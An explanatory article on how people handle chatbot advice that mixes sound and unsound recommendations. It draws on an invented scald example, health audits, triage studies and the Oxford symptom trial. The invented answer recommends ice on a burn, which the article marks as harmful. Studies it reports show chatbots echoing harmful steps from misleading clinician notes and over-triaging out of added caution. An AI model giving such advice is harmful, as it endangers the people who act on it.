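# How people act on partly correct chatbot advice

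## What does it mean for chatbot advice to be partly correct?

Partly correct advice is an answer that contains at least one sound and one unsound recommendation, or that omits something essential. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in reply to text. They often give several recommendations at once, so someone who asks about a rash or a pension may get half a dozen suggestions and have to decide which to follow. Researchers study how often answers are partly correct, whether people can tell the good parts from the poor ones, and what people then do. Most of the direct evidence concerns health, including an Oxford trial in which members of the public used chatbots to judge symptoms.

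A claim is a single statement that a reader can judge true or false on its own, such as "ice limits the damage from a burn." A recommendation is an instruction or suggestion to take a single action, such as "put ice on the burn."

### An example: a scalded hand

Suppose that someone draining pasta tips boiling water over the back of one hand. The skin is red and a blister is forming. They ask a chatbot what to do and get five recommendations, invented here for illustration:

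1. Hold the hand under cool, not cold, running water for 20 minutes.
2. Take off any rings or watch before the hand swells.
3. Press ice cubes straight onto the skin to draw out the remaining heat.
4. Lay cling film over the burn, which keeps the warmth in and helps the skin to heal.
5. See a doctor if the pain becomes unbearable.

The advice about running water is sound. Britain's National Health Service, on its *Burns and scalds* page, recommends 20 minutes under cool running water, as soon as possible and within three hours of the injury. The Northern Ireland government's website, nidirect, recommends 30 minutes on its own *Burns and scalds* page. The American Heart Association (2024), in first-aid guidelines written with the American Red Cross, says 5 to 20 minutes may be reasonable and cites a meta-analysis of four studies that found no clearly best duration. A user who reads "30 minutes"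 elsewhere therefore hasn't found an error in the chatbot's advice.

Taking off rings is also sound advice. Burned tissue swells, and the American Heart Association recommends removing jewellery before it can constrict the blood supply. Covering a burn with cling film is standard British advice, provided that people cool the burn first and lay the film over it rather than wrapping it round.

The ice is harmful. The American Burn Association's *Burn First Aid* warns that ice can worsen the damage, and both the British Burn Association's *First Aid Clinical Practice Guidelines* and St John Ambulance's *What are burns and scalds?* rule it out. One reason, according to the Cleveland Clinic's *Should you put ice on a burn or not*, is that a deeper burn can damage nerves, so the person may not feel that the skin has become too cold. The American Heart Association allows ice wrapped in cloth, for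 ten minutes at most, on a superficial burn with intact skin when there is no clean running water. That exception doesn't apply to the pasta cook, who has a working tap, a blister and no cloth.

The chatbot's advice to use ice is harder to check than it looks. The NHS's older *Treatment* page, reviewed in June 2022, included the words "Never use ice". The current page, reviewed in March 2026, doesn't mention ice. A careful user who checked the chatbot's answer against the current page alone would find nothing to contradict that advice.

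The advice about when to see a doctor sets a poor threshold because it relies on pain, and a serious burn may be painless, as nidirect points out. The American Heart Association advises prompt evaluation by a health professional for any partial-thickness burn (roughly, one deep enough to blister) on the hands, since such burns may need surgery to prevent permanent disability. The official lists differ here too, though none of their thresholds depends on how much the burn hurts. In 2022 the NHS advised people with burns on the hands to go to hospital, while its current list of emergencies includes large or deep burns and those on the face, genitals or bottom, and directs anyone unsure to the 111 helpline.

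Real chatbots seem to give better advice than this about ice. In *A Comparison of Large Language Models on First Aid Treatment*, Stevens, McCuskey and colleagues (2025) asked six chatbots a standard list of questions about minor burns, and all six advised against using ice. The faults they found were omissions. ChatGPT's answers did not mention removing jewellery and clothing, and Gemini's did not include burns over major joints among the reasons to seek medical attention.

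### How sound and unsound advice combine

The ice is a wrong item in an otherwise good list, the simplest mixture of right and wrong advice. A user who recognises that it is wrong can strike it out without losing any of the good advice.

The advice about the doctor recommends the right action with the wrong urgency. Health researchers call advice that is less urgent than the case requires under-triage, and advice that is more urgent over-triage. Discarding the item would leave the user with no advice to see a doctor at all. The user has to correct it instead, which requires both doubting the chatbot's threshold for seeing a doctor and knowing the proper one.

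The advice to cover a burn with cling film is right, but the reason given, that the film holds warmth in, is wrong. According to the British Red Cross' *First aid for burns* page, the film keeps the area clean and reduces pain by keeping air off the skin. First aid for a burn aims to remove heat, and the Red Cross advises against butter because oils retain it. A user who follows the cling-film advice comes to no harm this time, but one who also believes the reason might put butter on the next burn.

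Researchers have begun to treat a recommendation and its justification separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, describes work on cases where the AI's prediction is correct but its explanation is not, or the reverse. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues used everyday moral dilemmas and varied an AI adviser's decision and its reasons independently. They judged the advice by how well it fit the user's own values, so the study does not show how people handle factual mistakes.

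The burn answer also contradicts itself by recommending water that is "not cold" and then ice. A reader who knows nothing about burns can still notice this and see that at least one of the two recommendations needs checking, though not which one.

Finally, the user has a growing blister, but none of the answer's five items warns against bursting it, as the NHS and several first-aid bodies do. A reader could check every sentence in the answer and still not discover this omission.

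### Accepting, rejecting and selecting

A user can accept all of a partly correct answer, reject all of it, or accept only some parts. Reliance means acting on the chatbot's advice or adopting its answer as one's own. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish these behaviours from trust, which is an attitude, since people may rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time.

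Discrimination is how much more often a person follows sound advice than unsound advice:

Discrimination = P(follow | sound) − P(follow | unsound)

Here P(follow | sound) is the share of sound recommendations that the person follows, and P(follow | unsound) is the share of unsound recommendations that they follow. The result ranges from 1, for someone who follows all the sound advice and none of the unsound, to −1, for someone who does the reverse. It is zero when the person follows sound and unsound advice at the same rate.

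The burn answer has three sound recommendations (water, jewellery, cling film) and two unsound ones (ice, and waiting until the pain is unbearable). Three hypothetical users might respond differently. Ana follows all the advice. Ben distrusts chatbots and ignores all of it. Carla remembers from a first-aid course that ice is bad for burns, so she skips it but follows the rest, including the advice to wait.

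| User | Sound advice followed | Unsound advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Ben | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Carla | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Discrimination equals 1 − O − U, where O is the rate of overreliance, P(follow | unsound), and U is the rate of underreliance, 1 − P(follow | sound). Ana follows all the advice (O = 1, U = 0) and Ben follows none of it (O = 0, U = 1), yet both score 0. A study therefore needs to report the two rates as well as discrimination.

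Someone who selects among the items of advice can still score badly. If Carla had found 20 minutes at the tap tedious and used the ice instead, she would have followed two of the three sound items and both unsound ones, for a discrimination score of 2/3 − 1, or −1/3.

Many experiments measure something other than discrimination. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of people's final decisions and 8 measured how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement doesn't measure whether people told good advice from bad. Suppose two users each follow three of the five burn recommendations, so both agree with the chatbot 60% of the time. The first follows the three sound items and has a discrimination of 1. The second follows the sound advice about jewellery and the two unsound items, on ice and the pain threshold, and has a discrimination of 1/3 − 1, or −2/3.

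A summary score can improve even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on how far people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If people follow all advice a little more, they get more decisions right whenever most of the advice is right.

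Discrimination also doesn't account for what the person would have done anyway. Someone who was already going to run a burn under the tap has not meaningfully relied on a chatbot that recommends it. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide first, then see the advice and choose whether to revise their decision. Researchers can then count how often people who began wrong switch to correct advice (relative AI reliance) and how often people who began right reject wrong advice (relative self-reliance). This is harder to measure outside a laboratory, because people with a fresh burn rarely write down a first answer before asking a chatbot.

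### What a single accuracy score leaves out

Suppose the chatbot's developer corrects the advice about the doctor. Four of the five recommendations are now sound, so the answer scores 80%. If the remaining bad advice, about the ice, were replaced with a suggestion to drink a glass of milk, the answer would still score 80%, but nobody would be worse off for following it.

Mostly accurate advice can still leave a user worse off, because one bad recommendation can do more harm than the others do good. Suppose a chatbot gives five recommendations for treating a burn, and all are sound except the one to apply ice. Suppose also that each sound recommendation has a benefit of 1 and the ice has a harm of 6. These weights are invented, and the real harm would depend on the burn and on how long the ice stayed on. A user who follows everything ends at 4 − 6 = −2, one who ignores the chatbot ends at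 0, and one who leaves out only the ice ends at 4. With these weights, an answer that is 80% accurate is worse than no answer for a user who follows all of it.

An average accuracy score can hide where chatbot advice is wrong and how much the errors matter. In *Can ChatGPT-4o Handle the Heat?*, Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) had burns consultants mark ChatGPT's advice on 20 burn scenarios against British Burn Association guidelines. The overall accuracy of 78% was the mean of five scores: 100% on when to refer the patient, 90% on safety warnings, 85% on first aid, 85% on dressings and 30% on pain relief. The researchers attributed the low pain relief score largely to minor gaps rather than critical errors, so even the separate scores do not show how serious the faults were. In *Evaluation of Accuracy and Clarity of AI Burn First Aid Responses*, Ahn and Chang (2026) report accuracy ratings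 between 7.4 and 8 out of 10 from burn professionals. They note separately that the answers varied on how long to run the water and whether to use plastic wrap, which are details that someone treating a burn needs.

### Wrong throughout and wrong in part

Many experiments on AI advice use answers that are wholly right or wholly wrong. A wholly wrong answer about burns might recommend butter, a tight bandage and bursting the blister. The best response is to reject all of it, which takes only one decision. A partly correct answer might recommend running water as well as butter. A user who rejects that whole answer misses the good advice about running water, so they need to judge each item separately.

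Readers are also more likely to notice a problem when more of the advice is wrong. Suppose a reader has a 30% chance of recognising any one bad recommendation, independently of the others. The chance of spotting at least one of five bad recommendations is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, compared with 30% for a single bad one among four good ones. Assuming independence exaggerates this difference, because people who know first aid will recognise most of the errors and people who do not will recognise few, but the chance is still higher with five errors than with one. Experiments with wholly wrong answers could therefore make people look more vigilant than they would be with mixed ones.

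If the whole answer in an experiment is wrong, researchers could also overlook users who reject correct advice along with the error. A user who spots the mistake about ice may decide that the chatbot is useless and turn off the tap. In such an experiment, rejecting the whole answer counts as a success.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that standard measures of reliance, such as rates of agreement and switching, treat advice as either correct or incorrect, while users of LLMs may rely on some parts of an output and reject others. They found few studies of reliance on LLMs, and most of those asked people to judge whether factual statements were true or false. One of the measures they propose instead is whether people accept each component of an answer. For the burn answer, this would mean recording separately what the user did about the tap, the rings, the ice, the cling film and the doctor.

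## How often does one answer mix sound and unsound advice?

Even a very accurate chatbot will often make a mistake somewhere in a long answer, because every claim is another chance to be wrong. Suppose that each claim is right with probability p, and that an error in one claim makes an error in the others no more or less likely. The probability that all n claims in an answer are right is then:

P(wholly right) = pⁿ

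If each claim in a chatbot's answer has a 98% chance of being correct, an answer with 30 claims has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of being entirely correct. The other 45% of answers contain at least one error, and almost all of these are partly correct, because the chance that all 30 claims are wrong is negligible (0.02³⁰).

| Accuracy per claim | Wholly right with 7 claims | Wholly right with 30 claims |
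|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93% | 74% |
| 98% | 87% | 55% |
| 95% | 70% | 21% |

The number of claims in a real answer depends on what one counts. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT. On average, its answers named 6.7 clinical concepts that the patient had not mentioned, such as diagnoses, tests and referrals. The answers were roughly 400 words long, so they also made many more claims, about symptoms, causes and timing.

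### When errors cluster

Errors tend to cluster in the same answer. A chatbot that mistakes shingles for eczema will probably also recommend the wrong cream and the wrong time to see a doctor. When errors cluster, the same number of them fall in fewer answers, so more answers are entirely right than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, 2% of answers are entirely wrong, 98% are entirely right and none are mixed.

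A milder case is more realistic. Suppose that one question in ten is hard, and the chatbot gets 11% of its claims wrong on those but only 1% on the rest. It still gets 98% of all claims right. With 30 claims per answer, about 67% of answers are wholly right, compared with 55% when every claim is equally likely to be wrong. Fewer answers contain errors, but those that do have an average of 1.8 wrong claims instead of 1.3.

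OpenAI publishes error rates both per claim and per answer, which allows a rough check of the formula. Its system card for GPT-5, the safety document released with the model in August 2025, gives figures for typical ChatGPT traffic with web browsing turned on. The fourth column of the table below applies the formula to those figures, assuming every answer has the average number of claims.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Correct claims per answer | Answers with any error, if errors were independent | Answers with a major error, as reported |
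|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 7.2 | 29% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 5.9 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 7.7 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 6.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The reported rates are far below the calculated ones. Clustering may explain part of the gap, but the last column also leaves out minor errors, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

OpenAI again used an AI grader with web access to check GPT-5.2 for factual errors. According to the news site Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its answers, about one in 17, contained a major error. In the same comparison, GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of answers. The earlier card gave 4.5% and 4.8%, so figures from different cards are not comparable. The figures also describe older models, since OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's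 default models in August 2026.

### Audits of health answers

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the answers that four chatbots, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3, gave to 222 common patient questions between September and December 2024. Doctors judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's, with the other two in between. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o.

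An answer counted as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it, so an unsafe answer could be mostly good. For instance, Gemini correctly said that breastfeeding with herpes is possible, but then suggested feeding the baby milk expressed from the affected breast, which could pass on an infection that is often fatal in infants. Llama's tips for getting playdough out of a child's ear included tweezers, which can perforate the eardrum. The doctors didn't count the sound parts of each answer, so the study gives the share of answers that contained something dangerous, but not how much of the advice in those answers was good.

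The chatbots also tended to do well or badly on the same questions. All four gave acceptable answers to 80 of the 222 questions and problematic answers to nine. If they had failed independently, the expected numbers would have been about 49 and two. Some questions, such as what to do about bleeding in pregnancy, are evidently hard for every chatbot, so asking a second chatbot for confirmation is a weaker check than it appears. Part of the pattern may come from the judging, though, because a single doctor assessed all four answers to each question and some doctors are stricter than others.

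Audits from September 2026 found about one in ten chatbot answers unsafe or potentially unsafe. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, reviewers put 28 of 300 answers about diabetic nerve pain in this category, rating 10 as minor concerns, 12 as moderate and 6 as major. In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, the figure was 16 of 150 answers about recurrent mouth ulcers.

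These rates depend on how answers are scored. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, an audit of advice on bacterial vaginosis, classes an answer as unsafe if any one statement could plausibly contribute to harm, so longer answers have more chances to fail, and an answer with one bad suggestion among ten gets the same label as one that is bad throughout.

Few audits have a category for partly correct answers, but *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* does. It covers 6,291 answers about rheumatology from chatbots supplied with medical guidelines, and classes 79.1% as correct, 14.9% as partially correct and 6.0% as incorrect. Some errors came from the guidelines. One answer said that no drug of a certain type was approved for ankylosing spondylitis, which was true when the guideline came out but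 no longer is. An LLM graded the answers, and its separate ratings of how closely they followed the guidelines agreed only weakly with physicians' ratings. "Partially correct" covered only answers with minor or outdated inaccuracies, so an otherwise good answer with one dangerous error would have counted as incorrect.

Correct advice can also come with false support. In *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*, researchers gave seven test prompts to a specialist assistant and rated all seven answers partially correct. The assistant's safety suggestions were plausible, but it often cited the wrong sections of the guidelines or made up details.

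Human experts make mistakes too. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, reviewers marked 17.3% of experts' answers as incorrect, compared with 5.4% of chatbots' answers, even though the chatbots included models as old as ChatGPT-3.5. The reviewers also counted answers that left out key information as incorrect.

All these audits graded replies to prepared questions. In their report on the Oxford trial (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*), Bean, Payne and colleagues instead counted correct and incorrect suggestions in conversations with members of the public.

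### Harmful and missing recommendations

The most detailed audit of separate recommendations, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), covers advice to doctors. It uses 100 cases adapted from written requests that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. The researchers listed 4,249 actions that someone might recommend, including bad ones, and three physicians rated each from 1 to 9. An action rated 7 or higher belongs in a good answer, so leaving it out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is an error of commission.

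The researchers tested 20 LLMs and four AI tools built for clinicians. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so by this measure even the weakest system was better than no advice. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, but the automated grader often scored an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it.

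One case involved a woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the infusion, but more slowly, after preventive medication and with checks every 15 minutes. Those precautions would make an infusion safer, but they could also make the decision to give it look more careful than it was.

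Errors clustered in this test as well. Each case had ten variants that differed in details irrelevant to the right advice. Results for variants of the same case were strongly correlated, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 (1 would mean that the result depended only on the case).

*IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm in what models left out than in what they recommended. Average scores for harm by omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across six models, while no model averaged more than 0.61 for harmful advice. The grader and the model with the lowest omission score were both versions of Anthropic's Opus, so the ranking of models deserves some caution.

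If most serious faults are omissions, the typical unsound answer contains sound recommendations but lacks an essential one. Counts of false claims, such as those in OpenAI's system cards, do not include omissions.

### How rubric scores give partial credit

Many benchmarks score answers against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should or should not contain. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health answers, uses criteria that doctors wrote for each conversation. An answer gains points for each criterion it meets that describes something a good answer should do, and loses points for each one that describes a fault. The score is the answer's total divided by the highest possible total.

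Suppose an invented rubric for the scalded hand gives 10 points for cool running water, 4 for taking off rings, 4 for cling film and 7 for seeing a doctor promptly, and deducts 7 for recommending ice. An answer that contains all four good recommendations and the ice earns 25 − 7 = 18 points out of 25. An answer that contains only the water, the rings and the cling film also earns 18. Both score 72%, although the first reader needs to reject a harmful suggestion and the second needs to realise that the advice to see a doctor is missing.

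A rubric can also miss a fault that nobody anticipated. If the doctors hadn't thought of ice, the first answer would score 100%. Draelos and colleagues argue that there are essentially limitless ways to give bad medical advice, and that HealthBench penalises only the ones that doctors wrote down beforehand. Wu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in their own list of actions by asking eight LLMs for both appropriate and inappropriate recommendations.

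They also give half credit for a recommendation that is only partly right, such as the correct drug at a different dose. The half mark doesn't show whether the dose was too low to work or high enough to be dangerous. They do weight errors by severity, though, at 1 for mild harm, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe.

Averaging over many answers hides even more, because the average doesn't show how many answers were partly correct. A chatbot that averages 90% may have given nine perfect answers and one worthless one, or ten answers that each lost a tenth of their points. Users get partly correct answers only in the second case.

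### Triage tests

Triage tests check only whether a chatbot correctly recommends how urgently the user should seek care. The quality of the rest of the answer doesn't affect the result. These tests therefore measure how often chatbots get that crucial recommendation wrong, but not how often their answers mix good and bad advice.

In January 2026, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested OpenAI's newly launched health service for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 case descriptions and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had commented on the symptoms. In each of its 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department.

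ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies, advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It recommended overly urgent care in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases, though it never sent those patients to an emergency department.

The 64 emergency responses covered only a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health recognised the emergency in all 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would give an under-triage rate of 17% instead of 52%, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of emergencies.

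Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object to the format of the test in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They argue that no competent clinician would triage a patient from one message. The prompt told the chatbot to pick a level of care even if it would normally ask clarifying questions, to use only the information in the message, and to answer with one of four letters.

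To test the effect of the format, they gave five other models an asthma case of their own, 25 times with four lettered options and 25 times with free text. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

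These results support the objection to the four-letter format more than the objection to the ban on clarifying questions. Lifting the ban had no comparable effect, but the critics also used single messages, so they didn't test what happens when a user answers the chatbot's questions. With the original prompts, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of both the asthma and the diabetes case, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of the asthma versions and 9 of the diabetes versions. The critics couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. Their results show that 52% is not a stable rate for chatbots in general, but not how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use.

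*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency and found a very different pattern. The chatbots recommended care that was not urgent enough in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%). Of all 786 errors, 763 (97.1%) were too urgent. About three-quarters of the trials were not emergencies, which left far more room for errors in the urgent direction. Even so, the chatbots recommended overly urgent care in about 61% of the non-emergency trials and insufficiently urgent care in none.

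Several differences between the tests could explain the gap between 52% and 5.5%:

- **The cases.** In the asthma and diabetes cases, the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress, and ChatGPT Health often noticed the warning signs but treated them as mild. The psychiatric messages, with a median length of 564 words, contained every fact needed to judge the urgency.
- **The system.** Ramaswamy and colleagues tested one consumer product running on a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 models directly, without the instructions and safeguards that companies add to their apps. The choice of product clearly matters, because OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, under-triaged only 12.5% of emergencies on the ChatGPT Health cases.
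- **The threshold for raising the alarm.** Psychiatric chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also over-triaged more. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that developers have made models especially cautious about mental health after publicity about the risks.

The four-letter format probably isn't the explanation, because the main psychiatric test also used it. When the researchers asked for a free-text recommendation instead, the share of missed emergencies fell only slightly, to 3.8%.

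In general medicine, too, chatbots usually err by giving advice that is too urgent. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 real cases, ten times each. The best model was right 74% of the time, and 70% of all errors concerned people who could have looked after themselves at home. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 216 of 217 errors were too urgent. Only two of the cases were emergencies, so the study is weak evidence of how often these models miss one.

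### Unsafe shops and commercial clinics

Outside triage, chatbots often answer with a list of places to go, which can include one bad entry among several good ones. In November 2026, Landymore reported in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that researchers at the company Podqi had asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as shops that impersonate real retailers or sell knock-offs, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

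Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. The report doesn't include the number of genuine shops in the same answers.

The links in an answer can also vary in quality. According to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots about stem cell treatment for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, or about nine per answer. Of these links, 49.1% led to research institutions and 23.4% to businesses selling treatments, an average of about two commercial links per answer. The commercial share ranged from 0.8% for Grok to 53% for Llama, with Claude at 4% and ChatGPT at 24%.

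The researchers found that many of these clinics make unsupported claims about their treatments. When a chatbot cites them beside university research, the two look equally reliable. A link to a clinic is not itself a recommendation, though, and the cited page may be accurate.

### How the user's wording changes the mix

The same chatbot can give better or worse advice depending on what the user writes. In the Podqi test, questions about a brand's regional website were especially likely to bring up risky shops. In *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions*, the most potentially harmful answers came from requests for home remedies, such as ways to whiten teeth or relieve toothache. Asking for a home remedy can prompt the chatbot to list some even when the best advice is to see a dentist.

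Chatbots also tend to accept the user's assumptions. In an example from Draelos and colleagues, GPT-4o answered a question about treating "pregnancy sciatica" with ways to ease the pain. The answer did not mention that back pain in pregnancy can be a sign of early labour. Each suggestion might have been reasonable if the user's diagnosis was right.

Other people's opinions can also change a chatbot's advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks such as a friend's assurance that the symptoms were nothing serious. In cases where two levels of urgency were defensible, these remarks raised the share of responses with shifted triage advice from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most shifts stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable, and the remarks had no significant effect on under-triage in clear-cut cases.

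The largest study of this kind, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of clinicians' input on 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 published hospital cases. Each model first assessed a case alone, then saw it again with notes from either an expert or a misguided clinician and an instruction to do its own analysis. The expert's notes included the correct diagnosis, while the misguided clinician's notes omitted it and proposed some harmful next steps.

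With the expert's notes, the share of responses that included the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the models could copy it from the notes. With the misguided notes, that share fell by an average of 5.4 points, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Models also repeated harmful steps from the notes. GPT-4o repeated 90.2% of the steps that clinicians rated potentially severely harmful and 77.8% of those they rated potentially fatal. For Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting, the figures were 31.1% and 11.1%.

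The notes didn't cause all of this, since a model might have proposed some of the same steps without them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the misguided notes hardly increased the overlap with the clinician's list. Patients' messages may also affect answers differently from a clinician's notes. Still, the experiment shows how one message can improve part of an answer and damage another. A user who describes the symptoms well but adds a bad idea may get that idea back among the sound recommendations, where it would seem confirmed.

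A chatbot can give a different mix of sound and unsound advice each time it is asked the same question. When Pu and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same question several times, about two-thirds of the clinical concepts that appeared in either of two answers appeared in both. In tests by Kopka and colleagues, the model o4-mini-high gave the right triage advice on some attempts and the wrong advice on others for 20 of the 45 cases. Harmful advice is often less consistent than sound advice, so comparing repeated answers can help filter it out. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the steps that a model repeated in most of 20 runs, the share of potentially fatal steps it echoed fell from 32.1% to 5.3%.

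## What happened when members of the public used chatbots to judge symptoms?

In the Oxford trial, people who asked a chatbot about symptoms chose the right level of care about as often as people who used a search engine or their other usual sources, but they were less likely to name a condition that could explain the symptoms. The same chatbots did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the cases directly. Much of the correct information was therefore lost between the chatbot and the participant's final answer. Bean and colleagues ran the trial between August and October 2024 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

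### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who must decide whether and how to seek care. The conditions were the common cold, allergic rhinitis (hay fever and similar allergies), tinnitus, anaemia, ulcerative colitis, gallstones, renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), pneumonia, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). A University of Oxford statement gives two examples: a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and a new mother who feels constantly breathless and exhausted. Each scenario also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

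The three doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right disposition, meaning the level of care the person should seek. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, and an ambulance. Four other doctors then read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers and listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers merged the four lists, so a condition counted as relevant if any of these doctors had named it.

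The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups, each demographically similar to the national population. Three groups used a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers). Participants did not know which model they were using. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each person handled at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

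Participants first said which healthcare service they needed, and their answer was correct only if it exactly matched the doctors' choice. They then named all the conditions they considered relevant to their choice of service. This second answer was correct if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list, even if others were wrong.

### Where the correct information went missing

The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions straight to the models, 60 times per scenario for each model. They then searched the participants' conversations for any conditions mentioned, which lets readers trace correct information from the model to the final answer.

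| Share with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition appeared in 94.9% of the models' answers when they worked alone, about 69% of their conversations with participants, and less than 34.5% of participants' final answers. The larger drop, at least 34 percentage points, came between the conversation and the final answer. Even if everyone who listed a relevant condition had taken it from the chatbot, only about half of the participants whose conversations contained one would have listed one.

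Users did not reliably give better answers when their chatbot's conversations mentioned a relevant condition more often. Conversations with Command R+ did so most often, though its lead over the other two models could have been due to chance. Yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions, between 0.34 and 0.43 on average, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for users of GPT-4o.

The drop in the first step is partly due to a difference between the tasks. When tested alone, each model received all the facts and a request to name conditions, whereas participants chose which facts to pass on and what to ask. A participant who asked only whether to call an ambulance might never have prompted the chatbot to name a condition.

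The scoring may explain some of the second drop. A participant who copied down every condition mentioned in the conversation would have been correct about 69% of the time, twice the actual rate. Participants who narrowed the list to one likely condition gained nothing for leaving out wrong ones, and lost the point if they left out the only right one. The question asked for all relevant conditions, but its example, "suspected broken bone", was a single condition, so some participants may have thought one good guess was enough.

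The control group answered the same question, was scored the same way, and did better than the chatbot users. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, 47% of the control group's responses included a relevant condition. The group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. It was also 1.57 times as likely to name a "red flag" condition, which the doctors had marked as serious.

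### Choosing the level of care

The models were much weaker at judging urgency than at naming conditions. Given the full scenarios, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%, an average of 56.3%. Participants in every chatbot group were right less than 44.2% of the time. Across all four groups, participants were right 43.0% of the time, better than the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

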